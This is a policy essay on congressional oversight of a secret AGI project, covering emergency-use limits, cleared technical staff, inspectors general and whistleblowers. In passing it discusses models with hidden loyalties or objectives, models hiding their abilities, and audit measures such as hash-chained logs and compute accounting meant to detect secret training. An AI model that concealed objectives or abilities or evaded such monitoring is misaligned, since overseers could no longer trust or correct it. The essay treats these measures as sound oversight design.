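Renewals need limits too. Three days after the September 11 attacks, Congress voted 98 to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House to authorize force against those responsible. The authorization had no end date, and presidents were still using it 20 years later. South Africa's constitution makes repeated extensions harder. A state of emergency ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. Each extension can last at most three months, and every extension after the first needs the votes of 60% of the members.

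| Rule | What starts the clock | Time before a vote | If legislators do nothing | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War Powers Resolution | The president's report, or the date it was due | 60 days, plus up to 30 to withdraw | Forces must stop fighting, but presidents dispute when this applies | By law, without limit |
| National Emergencies Act | The president's declaration | None required | The emergency continues if the president renews it | By the president, yearly, without limit |
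| 2021 reform bills | Forces entering hostilities, as the bills define them | 20 days | Funding stops | By law |
| Britain's Civil Contingencies Act | Ministers presenting emergency regulations to Parliament | 7 days | The regulations lapse | New regulations, for at most 30 days each |
| South Africa's constitution | The declaration | 21 days | The emergency ends | Three months each, with 60% support after the first |

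Strict rules can also lead a government to use a looser law instead. During the pandemic, neither Britain nor South Africa used the emergency powers in the table. British ministers relied mainly on public health laws, and a South African minister renewed a "state of disaster" month by month for two years without a parliamentary vote. The emergency clause should therefore be the only legal way to suspend the project's rules.

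### Ten days instead of sixty

Sixty days is too long a limit for the project, partly because AI improves quickly. At METR's growth rate, models would be able to complete tasks 46% longer at the end of that period than at the start, and the increase would be larger if AI sped up the research. Congress could remove most of this problem by limiting emergency use to models that had passed their tests before the attack began and capping their computing power. The other reason is that the military would grow more dependent on the AI with every week of use, even under those restrictions.

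Congress doesn't need 60 days either. It declared war on Japan the day after Pearl Harbor. Just Security cites such cases and short rescue missions to argue that less than a week would be enough for truly defensive action. Ten days would leave some time for a secret briefing and a debate over the terms.

A deadline this short could push members into approving anything while frightened and poorly informed, as the 2001 vote suggests. That is a good reason to make the first approval brief. If it lasted 30 days, members would vote again around day 40, when they could see what the AI had done.

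### Undoing a deployment

The deadline will have little effect if nobody can undo the deployment. Undoing it is easiest when the model stays on the project's own computers and commanders use it over a network, because the project can cut their access in minutes. Copies of the weights on ships or drones are much harder to recall, and an enemy might capture one.

Governments can lose control of software they hide in foreign networks. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges and is widely thought to be American and Israeli work, was programmed to stop spreading after June 24, 2012. By late 2010, it had already infected about 100,000 computers, and security companies had published detailed studies of how it worked.

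Dependence may be even harder to reverse. After two months of AI-run air defense, the crews who used to do the job would be out of practice, and members of Congress would have to choose between renewing the authority and leaving troops exposed. They would almost certainly renew it. Units should have to keep the older system staffed and ready throughout the emergency. The project should also store data from the fighting without training on it, because otherwise it would keep a better model after the emergency ended.

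Engineers could build part of the deadline into the machines by requiring each copy of the model in the field to have a digital key that expires on the tenth day. Jamming then couldn't disable a defense early, and nobody would have to send a shutdown order. The safety board should issue the keys. Congress couldn't hold them, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. A president could replace the board with loyalists, but someone would still have to risk prison by signing a new key after the legal deadline.

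### An emergency clause

The numbers are again judgments. In plain words, the clause could read:

1. The president may use a tested model in an unapproved way, or skip a waiting period or a board vote on wider access, only to respond to an armed attack or a cyberattack that threatens lives, or to an immediate threat of one. A signed order must name the model, the purpose and the units that will use it.
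2. No emergency permits a change in whom the model obeys, use in domestic surveillance or policing, training above the authorized ceiling, or any gap in logs and notices.
3. The clock starts when the president signs the order or when the model first gets the new access, whichever comes first. A ceasefire, a pause or a new order does not stop or restart it.
4. Both oversight committees get the order when the project does, a written report within 24 hours, and a full account within 4 days that includes a plan for removing the AI.
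5. If Congress is in recess, the president must call it back on the first day, or the authority ends after 72 hours. Each chamber must vote by the end of the eighth day.
6. The authority ends after 10 days unless Congress has approved more time by law. A spending law counts as approval only if it expressly says so.
7. An approval lasts at most 30 days. Congress may renew it twice under the fast procedure, for a total of 100 days, and after that only by ordinary legislation.
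8. The president has 10 days without a vote in any 12 months. If another attack comes after the president has used them, the president has 72 hours.
9. When the authority ends, the keys expire, and nobody may provide money, computers or staff for the use, whoever pays. For 5 more days the AI may keep running only where a sudden shutdown would endanger people, and it may not attack new targets.
10. Within 14 days of the end, the project must tell both committees which copies, software and data it could not recover, and cleared staff working for Congress must be able to check.
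11. If an armed attack makes it physically impossible for Congress to meet, the president gets one extra period of 10 days.

The exception for a Congress that can't meet comes from the War Powers Resolution, which also waives its 60-day limit in that case.

A president could still claim a constitutional right to continue past the tenth day, and that claim would be strongest during an ongoing missile attack. Congress can reduce this conflict by authorizing the most obvious defensive uses in advance, in the yearly rules on weapons. Ships that used the AI to shoot down missiles under those rules wouldn't need the emergency clause, so they could keep using it after the clause expired. The clause would then mostly govern uses that nobody had planned for, such as an AI-run cyberattack on the enemy's power grid. The president would have more than a week to persuade Congress to let such an attack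 continue past the tenth day.

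## Hiring cleared technical staff

A president who wants to keep an AI-run cyberattack going past the tenth day will send Congress an account of how the AI has behaved, and members will have about a week to decide whether to believe it. Most of them couldn't judge it alone, so they need congressional staff who understand AI and hold the right clearances.

### What the staff would do

Suppose the project reports that a new model solved 16 of 40 tasks in a hacking test, a score of 40%, and that the safety board would stop work at 50%. A trained aide would see that 40 tasks are too few to show that the model is below the limit, though a member might reasonably conclude that it is. By the standard formula for sampling error, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. With the same score on 400 tasks, the range would narrow to about 35% to 45%.

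The aide would then ask the engineers whether repeated attempts improve the model's results. If the model has a 40% chance at each task, it will solve a given task at least once in five tries about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup>). If it always solves the same 16 tasks and fails the rest, extra tries add nothing. The score is 40% in both cases, but the difference matters because a hacker can keep trying.

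Next the staff would rerun part of the test themselves or pay an outside laboratory to do it. The hardest part of their job is finding what the project left out. They could compare the tests the engineers planned with the tests they reported, or look for model versions that appear in the computer records but in no report. A standing file on each model would help. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes one for AI systems that agencies use, covering each system's purpose, evaluations, monitoring and successive versions.

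The usual oversight methods work poorly for AI. Committees can judge a satellite program by its budget and milestones because it has a clear beginning, middle and end. AI development is iterative, and failed experiments are a normal part of it, according to Just Security's *Artificial Intelligence in the Intelligence Community*.

Occasional reviews have problems too. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials, who described reviewers stepping in when a project started or changed and mostly losing touch after approving it. Some officials admitted to trimming projects before the reviewers saw them. Six interviews can't show how common these problems are, but they are a good reason to have some congressional staff at the project most days.

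### Who Congress has now

The House intelligence committee listed 35 staff in 2023, and its total ranged from 24 to 42 over the decade (Petersen 2023, *House of Representatives Staff Levels, 1977-2023*). The Senate intelligence committee listed 42 in 2022 (Petersen and Wolanin 2023, *Senate Staff Levels, 1977-2022*). Both counts come from telephone directories, so they are approximate. Together, these roughly 77 people oversee all the intelligence agencies.

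There appears to be no public count of how many cleared committee staff have training in AI. Both committees declined to comment on their technical expertise, according to The Intercept's *Congress may lack technical expertise to properly investigate Russian hacking* (2017). Budgets at the time were so tight that hiring a technical aide could mean losing a lawyer or policy expert.

Money is still short. The Senate committee has $18.0 million for the two years to February 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the House gave its committee $18.6 million for the current two-year Congress. Together they have about $18.3 million a year. The Senate committee may spend only $7,292 on individual consultants from October 2026 through February 2027, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. At $2,500 a day, that would pay for less than three days of a specialist's time.

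Senior congressional aides can earn a little over $200,000 a year, while experienced researchers at the leading AI companies often earn several times as much. Marsh warns that federal agencies can't match even what nonprofits pay AI specialists. Brian Babin, who chairs the House Science Committee, asked for a 32% larger budget partly to offer experts competitive salaries (Roll Call, *House committee chairs make a case for more funding*, 2025).

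In early 2025, the Pentagon agency that does most of the government's background checks took about eight months to process a typical Top Secret clearance. This delay nearly rules out fellowships as a way to staff oversight of a secret project. TechCongress, a nonprofit that Forethought suggests as a source of experts, has placed roughly a hundred technologists in congressional offices since 2016, usually for about a year. A fellow who applied for a clearance on the first day would have about four months left to use it.

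The largest pool of technical talent in Congress is at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Its science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025, including 42 with doctorates, according to GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025). A 15-person Innovation Lab builds data tools and advises on AI. The team can answer some questions from members of Congress within 24 hours. GAO lists microbiology, materials chemistry and aerospace engineering first among the team's areas of expertise, so probably only a minority of the 175 could evaluate a frontier model.

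GAO is also shrinking. Its acting head, Orice Williams Brown, asked in April 2026 for enough money to employ 3,210 people, 10% fewer than in late 2024 (Brown (2026), in *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request*). A 2025 budget proposal would have cut far more, at least 2,200 jobs, MeriTalk reported. GAO's access to secret programs has also been limited. An older article, R Street Institute's *Spooks on the Hill*, explains that GAO auditors couldn't investigate intelligence programs if the work touched on sources and methods. The oversight committees had set this limit themselves and could lift it for the project.

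### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress once had a technical agency of its own. In 1963 Senator Edward Bartlett complained that committees often got their expert advice from the same scientists who had conceived a program and would spend its money. In 1972 Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to study the likely effects of new technology. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* gives its history.

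A board of six senators and six representatives, half from each party, set the office's policies. The board appointed the director for up to six years, and the director sat on the board without a vote. The chair alternated between the chambers every two years. Any committee chair could request a study, and the board could issue subpoenas. Executive agencies had to supply any information the office requested.

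The office's budget started at $2 million in 1974 and peaked at $21.3 million in fiscal 1995. From 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, so it relied heavily on contractors for specialized knowledge. It produced about 750 publications, which supporters considered authoritative and balanced. Critics found them slow and expensive, and some considered them biased.

Critics of the Office of Technology Assessment argued mainly that GAO, the Congressional Research Service and the National Academies could do the same work. In 1995 a new Republican majority that wanted a smaller government cut off the office's funding, and it closed. GAO didn't begin its own technology assessments until 2002 and had produced only 16 by 2019. Lobbyists and companies filled much of the gap, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*. Lobbyists would be shut out of a secret project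 unless their clients worked on it.

Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could reopen the office by funding it. The House tried to do this in 2019 with $6 million, but the final spending law left the money out. The old law also forbids the office to operate laboratories or test facilities, and Congress would have to change that before the office could run its own tests on the project's models.

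### Four ways to employ the experts

Experts are less likely to report bad news if the people it would embarrass control their next job or their access.

| Arrangement | Who controls their next job | Who controls their access |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent committee staff | The committee's chair or senior minority member, and later perhaps an agency or contractor | The executive branch, which investigates them and approves special access |
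| Revived technology office with a cleared branch | A director who answers to a board split between the parties | The executive branch, though agencies have a legal duty to supply information |
| Detailees, on loan from laboratories or agencies | The employer they will return to | The same employer, which can recall them |
| Standing outside panel | Their universities, nonprofits or companies | The project, each time they visit |

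Committee staff would know best what members need, and each chamber can hire them without the president's agreement. But their jobs depend on elections, because when control of a chamber changes, the old majority's chairs become ranking members with smaller staffs. In the Senate, the minority gets at least 40% of the money for committee staff, so a committee with five technical posts would probably split them three to two between the parties. The parties might then have rival experts, none of whom has time to run a test.

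A revived technology office would protect its experts from an angry committee chair, but a hostile majority could close it by cutting its budget, as happened to OTA. If the law reviving the office also required the project to stop training new models whenever the office had no money, the project's supporters would have a reason to keep the office open.

Detailees often have specialized skills, some would already hold clearances, and Congress may not have to pay them. But an engineer on loan from a national laboratory that worked on the project would be judging colleagues and perhaps a future boss. Marsh suggests a related method for executive agencies, in which outside organizations lend experts and keep paying most of their salaries. The oversight staff shouldn't borrow experts this way if the lender sells AI or has a stake in the project.

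Congress could get more senior people for a part-time advisory panel than for its permanent staff, because panel members wouldn't have to give up their careers. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had such a panel, with ten public members on four-year terms. A panel that met every few months couldn't follow a project that changed every week, but it could check the permanent staff's methods once a year.

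Congress should combine these arrangements. Each oversight committee would have its own small team, and a cleared branch of a revived technology office would run tests for both. The panel would review the branch's work, and detailees would train the staff but never judge the project. The law should also give the executive branch 60 days to clear each hire and require it to send both committees written reasons for any refusal. Without a deadline, officials could weaken the unit by leaving applications unanswered.

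### Levels of access to the project

| Access | What staff can check | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Written reports | Whether the results support the conclusion | Anything the project leaves out |
| On-site visits | Whether the people and equipment match the reports | Work at a site the staff don't know about |
| Queries to the model | Whether it behaves as the project describes | Behavior that appears only in other conditions |
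| Independent evaluation | Whether the scores hold up in the staff's own tests | Abilities nobody thought to test for |
| Logs | What the model and its users did | Anything done on computers that keep no logs |

The staff need all five. The hidden-objective experiment by Marks and colleagues is a good reason to give independent evaluators the right to search the training data. The staff could search it on the project's own computers without removing any data or weights.

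Cleared staff would also have to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use. They could do this by comparing the two files' hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if anyone alters it. If the hashes matched, the models would be identical. The project shouldn't see the staff's test questions beforehand or train on them afterward.

Hashes can protect logs too. Each entry would carry a hash, a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's hash, so changing an old entry would invalidate every hash after it. The project could still recalculate all the hashes, so Congress should receive each one as the computers produce it.

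None of this would catch unlogged work. To find it, the staff could compare the logs with the project's total computing capacity. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If the logs covered 60 million, the engineers would have to explain the other 12 million. Repairs and idle time might account for some of the gap, but so could a secret training run.

### Using AI to search the logs

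Nobody could read all these logs, so the staff would need AI. Caputo argues that AI could let Congress query very large collections of government records far more cheaply than before. Software could also alert both committees' teams when, for example, an official asked the model to collect information about opposition politicians or someone switched off logging. Auditors are already testing ways to check companies that use a lot of AI labor, and Forethought wants to adapt those methods for classified work.

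Too many false alarms would make the system useless. Suppose the project's AI took a million actions a day and the software wrongly flagged one in every 1,000, producing 1,000 false alerts daily. Four analysts who spent 15 minutes on each alert could check only 128 in an eight-hour day. Even if they did nothing else, they could keep up only if the error rate fell below about one in 8,000.

The project's own model would be the worst choice for this job, because it might have a hidden loyalty and the project's engineers could adjust it or watch what the auditors asked it. It would also be the most tempting choice, because it would probably be the most capable model available and already be running on classified computers.

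Congress should use at least two models from different developers on computers that its own staff control. But if the project absorbed the leading companies, every strong American model might come from it. Congress could prepare by keeping copies of several models released before the project began. These would fall behind the project's models, but they could still match lists, find missing records and spot unusual patterns.

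The staff can test these tools by planting fake suspicious records in a copy of the logs. If the software found 90 out of 100, it would be missing about a tenth of that kind. This test is little help with kinds of abuse that nobody imagined, so analysts should also read a random sample of the records the software didn't flag.

### An example unit of 24 people

The budget below covers 15 technical staff and nine others. It uses $230,000 for each nontechnical employee because GAO's 2027 request averages about $233,000 per employee for pay and benefits. The other costs are assumptions, including $400,000 for each technical employee.

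| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lead committee's team | 3 technical staff, a lawyer and an investigator | $1.66 million |
| Second committee's team | The same | $1.66 million |
| Shared test branch | 5 test engineers, 4 log analysts and 5 managers, security and computer staff | $4.75 million |
| Computers | For audit software and small tests | $4.00 million |
| Secure rooms and travel | Offices in Washington and at the project | $2.00 million |
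| Outside panel | 10 experts for 30 days each at $2,500 a day | $0.75 million |
| Total | 24 staff | $14.82 million |

The project would have to provide the computing power for tests of its largest models, because $4 million would buy little of it. The unit's total cost is about four-fifths of what the two intelligence committees now spend together, so members would notice it in the legislative budget, but it would be only about 0.15% of the cost of a $10 billion-a-year project. Even at $1 million for each technical employee, the unit would cost less than $24 million.

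Pay limits are therefore a bigger obstacle than the total cost. Congress would need to exempt these 15 people from the limit on staff pay, which is a little over $200,000. Members, who earn $174,000, might dislike that, and voters might too. At ordinary pay, the unit could still attract people who cared about the work or had already made their money in industry, but probably fewer people with recent experience of the largest models.

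The unit should also recruit before it has vacancies. If people stayed three years on average, eight of the 24 would leave each year, and each replacement would wait about eight months for a clearance. To keep every post filled, the unit would need about five candidates in the clearance process at any time. They could practice on public models while they waited. Congress could hire the first group now, before it knows whether a project exists, because the same people could help it oversee the government's current testing of companies' models.

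## Getting information from inspectors general and whistleblowers

The 24 people in this unit could test the models and search the logs, but they would still be outsiders. The project's managers would write most of the documents the unit read and decide whom it met. An engineer who saw a manager drop a failed test from a report could save the unit weeks of searching, but the director has no reason to arrange a meeting. Congress therefore needs sources that the project's leaders don't choose. The main ones are inspectors general, who audit and investigate agencies from the inside, and whistleblowers, employees who report wrongdoing.

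The project may have fewer whistleblowers as AI does more of the work, because AI replaces people who could have refused or reported an unlawful order. The law governing the project could require at least three employees from different teams to have full access to the records of every model.

### What an inspector general can do

The Inspector General Act of 1978 put independent auditors inside the major departments, where they report to both the agency head and Congress. They can read the agency's records, take complaints from employees and subpoena documents from outside the government. The Pentagon's inspector general can also compel testimony from people who aren't federal employees, which would include a contractor's engineers. Each inspector general writes a report twice a year, which the agency head must send to Congress within 30 days. Serious problems must be reported sooner. The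 CIA's separate statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 403q*, requires the inspector general to tell the director immediately about "particularly serious or flagrant problems" and gives the director seven days to pass the report to the intelligence committees.

A third statute, from 2010, created an inspector general for the whole intelligence community. That official chairs a forum of the 12 inspectors general who together oversee the 18 intelligence agencies and offices.

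Agency heads normally can't block an inspector general's inquiry, but several national security officials can. The CIA director and the director of national intelligence may stop one to protect vital national security interests, and must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The defense secretary has a similar power over inquiries that touch on subjects such as war plans and intelligence, and Congress may wait up to 60 days for the reasons. The Inspector General Act of 1978 gives the energy secretary no such power. The president's choice of agency to house the project would therefore determine whether the official in charge could halt an investigation.

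An inspector general can have a legal right to files without being able to open them. The Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Semiannual Report* (2026) explains that the office has a right to any relevant record, however secret, but lacks the technical means to reach most records held outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its investigators often have to request records from units that may be close to the people under investigation, or even led by them. In the six months to March 2026, they met "substantive delays" and issued no subpoenas. The AGI project's inspector general should therefore have a read-only account on the project's computers from the first day.

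Inspectors general have uncovered serious abuses in secret programs. In May 2004 John Helgerson, the CIA's inspector general, finished a classified review of the agency's interrogations. He found that interrogators had threatened one prisoner with a handgun and a power drill, which went beyond what government lawyers had approved, and had waterboarded another 183 times. The CIA's director suspended the harsh techniques within weeks, though the agency soon resumed some of them. At first only the leaders of the intelligence committees could read the review. In 2007 Michael Hayden, then the CIA's director, ordered an inquiry into Helgerson's office.

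### A classified complaint, step by step

Suppose an NSA employee on the project learns that managers left a failed test out of a notice to Congress. The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 covers an "urgent concern", which includes a serious abuse or violation of law in an intelligence activity, a false statement to Congress, and reprisal against someone who reported such a concern. DeVine (2024), in *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*, sets out the procedure:

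1. The employee takes the complaint to an inspector general. If it goes first to the NSA's own, who acts for the Pentagon's in these cases, that office has 7 days to pass it on.
2. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint is credible and, if so, to send it to the head of the agency.
3. The agency head has 7 days to send it to the intelligence committees, with any comments. An agency head with a conflict of interest must return it, and it then goes through the defense secretary or the director of national intelligence.
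4. If the inspector general rejects the complaint or reports it inaccurately, the employee may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow that person's security instructions.

The process for sending a whistleblower complaint to Congress should take about three weeks, and courts can't review how the agency handles it. The agency head controls both routes to Congress, and in 2019 that control stopped a complaint on its way there.

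On August 12, 2019, an intelligence officer complained to Michael Atkinson, the intelligence community's inspector general, that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Atkinson judged the complaint credible and urgent. He sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26, the last day allowed. Maguire had until September 2 to give it to the congressional intelligence committees but instead consulted the White House and the Justice Department. The department's lawyers concluded that the complaint wasn't an urgent concern, because a president's phone call was not an intelligence activity under the director's authority.

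Atkinson had no power to send the complaint himself, but on September 9 he told the committees that it existed. They received it on September 25, after a subpoena and a public dispute, and the House impeached Trump in December. The following April, Trump gave Congress the required 30 days' notice of Atkinson's removal but put him on leave immediately, so the notice period did not keep him on the job.

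In 2026, the national intelligence director's office accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses (*DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump*). Even if the office is right about the evidence, Maguire's seven-day deadline had no exception for complaints he thought were weak.

Congress later gave inspectors general "sole authority" to decide what counts as an urgent concern. It also dropped the requirement that a complaint to the intelligence community's inspector general involve a matter under the national intelligence director's authority. Those changes closed the gap that Maguire's lawyers had used, but the director still controls the security instructions.

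In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence. According to PBS News' *Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took*, the acting inspector general found in June that one claim didn't appear credible: that Gabbard had distributed classified information along political lines. The complainant still had a legal right to go to Congress but needed instructions from Gabbard, who didn't provide them. The Gang of Eight saw a heavily redacted copy of the complaint on February 2, 2026, about nine months after it was filed. Three weeks later, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees wrote in a letter that the complainant still had no instructions (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). They also wrote that officials had cited executive privilege in refusing to show them the underlying intelligence report.

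Christopher Fox, who became inspector general in October 2025, blamed the delay on the complexity of the case, a government shutdown and the change of leadership in the office, according to the Washington Examiner's *Complaint against Gabbard alleges DNI withheld classified info for ‘political purposes’*. Fox also wrote that Gabbard hadn't known about the missing instructions. Republican lawmakers rejected the complaint after reading it. They may have been right on the merits, but an equally slow complaint about the AGI project would probably arrive too late, because at METR's growth rate, the tasks that models can complete become more than five times as long in nine months.

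### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, Trump dismissed 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, in two-sentence emails that cited "changing priorities". The law required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and "detailed and case-specific reasons" for each removal, and he gave neither. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes wrote that it was "obvious" Trump had broken the law but refused to reinstate them (Government Executive, *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides*, 2025). Reyes reasoned that the president could send the notice and fire them again a month later.

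Reyes then paused the case to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Storch v. Hegseth* shows that the two sides were preparing for final rulings in July 2026, mainly over money such as back pay. CBS News reported that by the September ruling Trump had nominated successors at five of the agencies, and that senators who had asked for the missing reasons had received no answer.

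Presidents can also influence the office by replacing an acting inspector general with anyone who already works in an inspector general's office. Trump did this at the Education Department after the acting inspector general told Congress that officials were stonewalling an investigation into staff cuts. In a critical piece, *Tulsi Gabbard’s hypocritical chokehold on whistleblowers*, the Freedom of the Press Foundation says that Gabbard placed an adviser in the intelligence community inspector general's office soon after the complaint about her arrived, and that Fox was her former aide.

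### What Trump v. Slaughter allows

The Supreme Court decided *Slaughter* 6–3 on June 29, 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that officials who wield executive power must answer to the president, who must be able to fire them at will. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had let Congress protect members of expert commissions from such firing.

The *Slaughter* ruling changes less for inspectors general than it seems to, because presidents could already fire them for any reason. The notice requirement remains in doubt. Government lawyers argued in the inspectors general's case that such limits are unconstitutional, and *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. But requiring a president to wait 30 days and explain a firing interferes with control of the executive branch much less than banning the firing would.

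The AGI project's expert safety board is in a weaker position, because a board that could block a company's training run would very likely be exercising executive power, and the president could then fire its members at will. Roberts conceded that some offices don't exercise executive power, but the examples were courts and the Federal Reserve, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). In November, a federal appeals court was considering how far the ruling reaches, in a dispute over two obscure boards (Birle (2026), *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling*).

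The Congressional Research Service suggests voting rules as a substitute for job protection. Suppose the board had five members, no more than three of them from one party, and needed four votes to approve a training run. If the president fired the two members from the other party, the remaining three could not approve a run until the Senate confirmed replacements. The law would also have to forbid temporary members, since otherwise the president could fill the seats without waiting for the Senate.

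The Court didn't decide whether Congress can still protect "inferior officers" from being fired. These officers work under a more senior official and are often appointed by a department head. An 1886 precedent, *United States v. Perkins*, allows such protections. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) discusses the first ruling on the question, in which a district judge upheld the protections of Mary Comans, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's fired finance chief. Judge Jesse Furman also ruled against firings that relied only on the president's constitutional power (Wagner, *Judge*, October 2026).

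If those rulings survive appeal, Congress could protect an inspector general's career deputy even though it can't protect the inspector general. Enforcing that protection may be slow. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which normally hears federal employees' appeals, has ruled that it can't hear cases brought by inferior officers fired under the president's constitutional power. The president can now fire the board's own members at will. Hampton Dellinger, whose office protected federal whistleblowers, stopped fighting his dismissal in March 2025 after losing in the appeals court.

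### A department's inspector general or a special one

Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that existing inspectors general have the technical expertise for an AGI project and suggests a special inspector general assigned to it alone. Congress created two such offices in 2008, one to track spending on the reconstruction of Afghanistan and another for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, the bank bailout. The Afghanistan office could follow money across the Pentagon, the State Department and the foreign aid agency, and the bailout office's criminal investigators helped convict several hundred people.

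| | Department's own inspector general | Special inspector general |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Already in office | Needs a law, an appointment and new staff |
| Reach | One department | The project, wherever it operates |
| Expertise | Audits and fraud, with little on frontier AI | Can hire AI specialists, though few also know auditing |
| Attention | Competes with the rest of the department | Full time |
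| Main weakness | May see only part of the project | One removal can disrupt the whole inquiry |

A special inspector general would suit a project that spans the Energy Department, the Pentagon and several companies. Hastings-Woodhouse would have the inspector general's staff try to break the project's safety methods, as a team at Anthropic does with that company's methods. But the title wouldn't protect its holder from being fired. Trump also dismissed John Sopko, the special inspector general for Afghanistan, in January 2025. Congress should let the departments' inspectors general keep their authority over the project, so that removing one official wouldn't end every inquiry.

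Congress could make the special inspector general an inferior officer whom a department head appoints and can fire only for cause. Courts might uphold that arrangement under *Perkins*, but the department head would choose the person who investigates the department. Senate confirmation seems better if a protected career deputy takes over after a removal. A president who fired the inspector general would then have to work with that deputy until the Senate confirmed a replacement.

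### When the engineers work for companies

Most of the project's engineers might be employees of AI companies, and their legal protection would depend on which agency held the contract. Contractors for intelligence agencies can use the 1998 complaint process, and a 2018 law improved their protection against reprisal. Someone who suffers reprisal can also ask the intelligence community's inspector general for an outside review after exhausting the agency's own process, as ODNI explains. A 2013 law, permanent since 2016, covers most other federal contractors but excludes work for intelligence agencies. An engineer's protections would therefore change if the project moved from an Energy Department laboratory to the NSA, even if the engineer's job stayed the same.

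The 2013 law covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement and a "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". An engineer who found a leaking fuel tank could easily meet the danger test, but one who thought there was a 2% chance that a model was hiding its abilities would struggle to, because they couldn't say when it would cause harm, to whom or how. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a proposal to protect anyone with a "reasonable belief" that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely.

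The 1998 law has a similar problem because it excludes differences of opinion about public policy. A manager could say that nearly any argument about whether a model is safe enough is a policy dispute.

Inspectors general could probably cope with a looser test, even though it could turn every technical disagreement into a formal complaint. In the six months to March 2026, the intelligence community's hotline handled 1,177 new contacts, of which 318 became complaints and only seven were submissions of urgent concerns. Fear probably keeps that last number down, so a better law would raise it, perhaps several times over. The harm would still be small, because these disclosures go to cleared investigators, not the press. The law could also list events that always qualify, such as a skipped test, an altered log or an unapproved change in whom the model obeys.

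Ordinary safety disagreements should have an easier route. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a dissent process like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, in which a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical objection and the employee can appeal. A colleague could present the objection to keep its author anonymous. The federal whistleblower office calls legal protection for using such channels "untested", so the statute would have to expressly protect employees and contractors who use them. Staff should also be free to go straight to the inspector general.

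Whistleblowers will find it harder to stay anonymous in an AI project. The law limits what an inspector general may reveal about a complainant, but DeVine points out that those limits don't apply to anyone else who learns the name. The project's own AI could search door records, messages and file access logs to work out who had complained. The law should make it a crime to use the AI this way, and the inspector general should take complaints on computers the project can't monitor.

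A company can punish a whistleblower quietly by moving them to other work, and the government can end their career by revoking their clearance. Under current law, an agency can defend against a reprisal claim by showing that it would probably have taken the same action if the person had not blown the whistle. The project's law should require clear and convincing evidence instead.

### Provisions for a hostile executive

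| What officials could do | Provision |
|---|---|
| Fire the inspector general without warning | Removal takes effect 30 days after both oversight committees receive the reasons, with full access until then |
| Choose a loyal temporary replacement | The senior career deputy takes over automatically |
| Hold back a complaint | The inspector general sends it to the director and both committees at the same time |
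| Withhold security instructions | Permanent instructions, written before the project starts, apply to every complaint |
| Stop an inquiry | A signed order reaches the committees within 72 hours and expires after 30 days |
| Revoke a complainant's clearance | Pay and clearance continue until an outside review ends, unless the inspector general agrees that the person is a security risk |
| Leave the office empty | After 60 days, GAO gets the same access |

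No stop order should cover an inquiry into whom the model obeys, its use inside the United States or the treatment of a whistleblower.

The executive branch would probably object most to direct reporting. In 1998 the Justice Department argued that letting employees give classified information to Congress without permission would violate the president's constitutional authority over secrets. This is a serious argument against disclosure to anyone an employee chooses, but it is weaker when an inspector general sends a complaint to committees that already receive the project's secrets. The director could still attach comments or ask for special handling.

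The notice rule needs a consequence that doesn't depend on a judge, since Reyes found a clear violation and still couldn't offer a useful remedy. Whenever an inspector general leaves, for any reason, the office should automatically send both committees a summary of every open inquiry. This wouldn't restrict the president's power to fire anyone, so it should be fairly safe in court. It would also remove one motive for firing an inspector general, because the firing would alert Congress to the inquiry.

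GAO is a useful backup because the president can't fire its head. Roberts left room for this independence in *Slaughter*, writing that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. GAO could inspect the project and report on it but not give it orders, and officials could still deny its auditors access.

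The law could discourage lockouts by tying access to the monthly statement that the director already has to sign. The intelligence community's inspector general must certify twice a year whether the office had full access to the information it needed. The project's inspector general, or the deputy or GAO auditor standing in, could do this every month. If the certificate was missing or showed that officials had refused access, the project couldn't spend money on new training until they opened the files.

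## Guarding the committee against capture

An inspector general can give the committee proof that managers skipped a test, but the members still have to care enough to act on it. Overseers sometimes come to serve the program they are supposed to check, which political scientists call capture. A captured member has seldom been bribed and usually believes in the program, knows far more about it than its critics do, and sees every delay as a failure.

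The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE) is the best American example of capture, because few committees have had more power to resist an agency, yet it ended up promoting the industry it oversaw.

### How members and staff change sides

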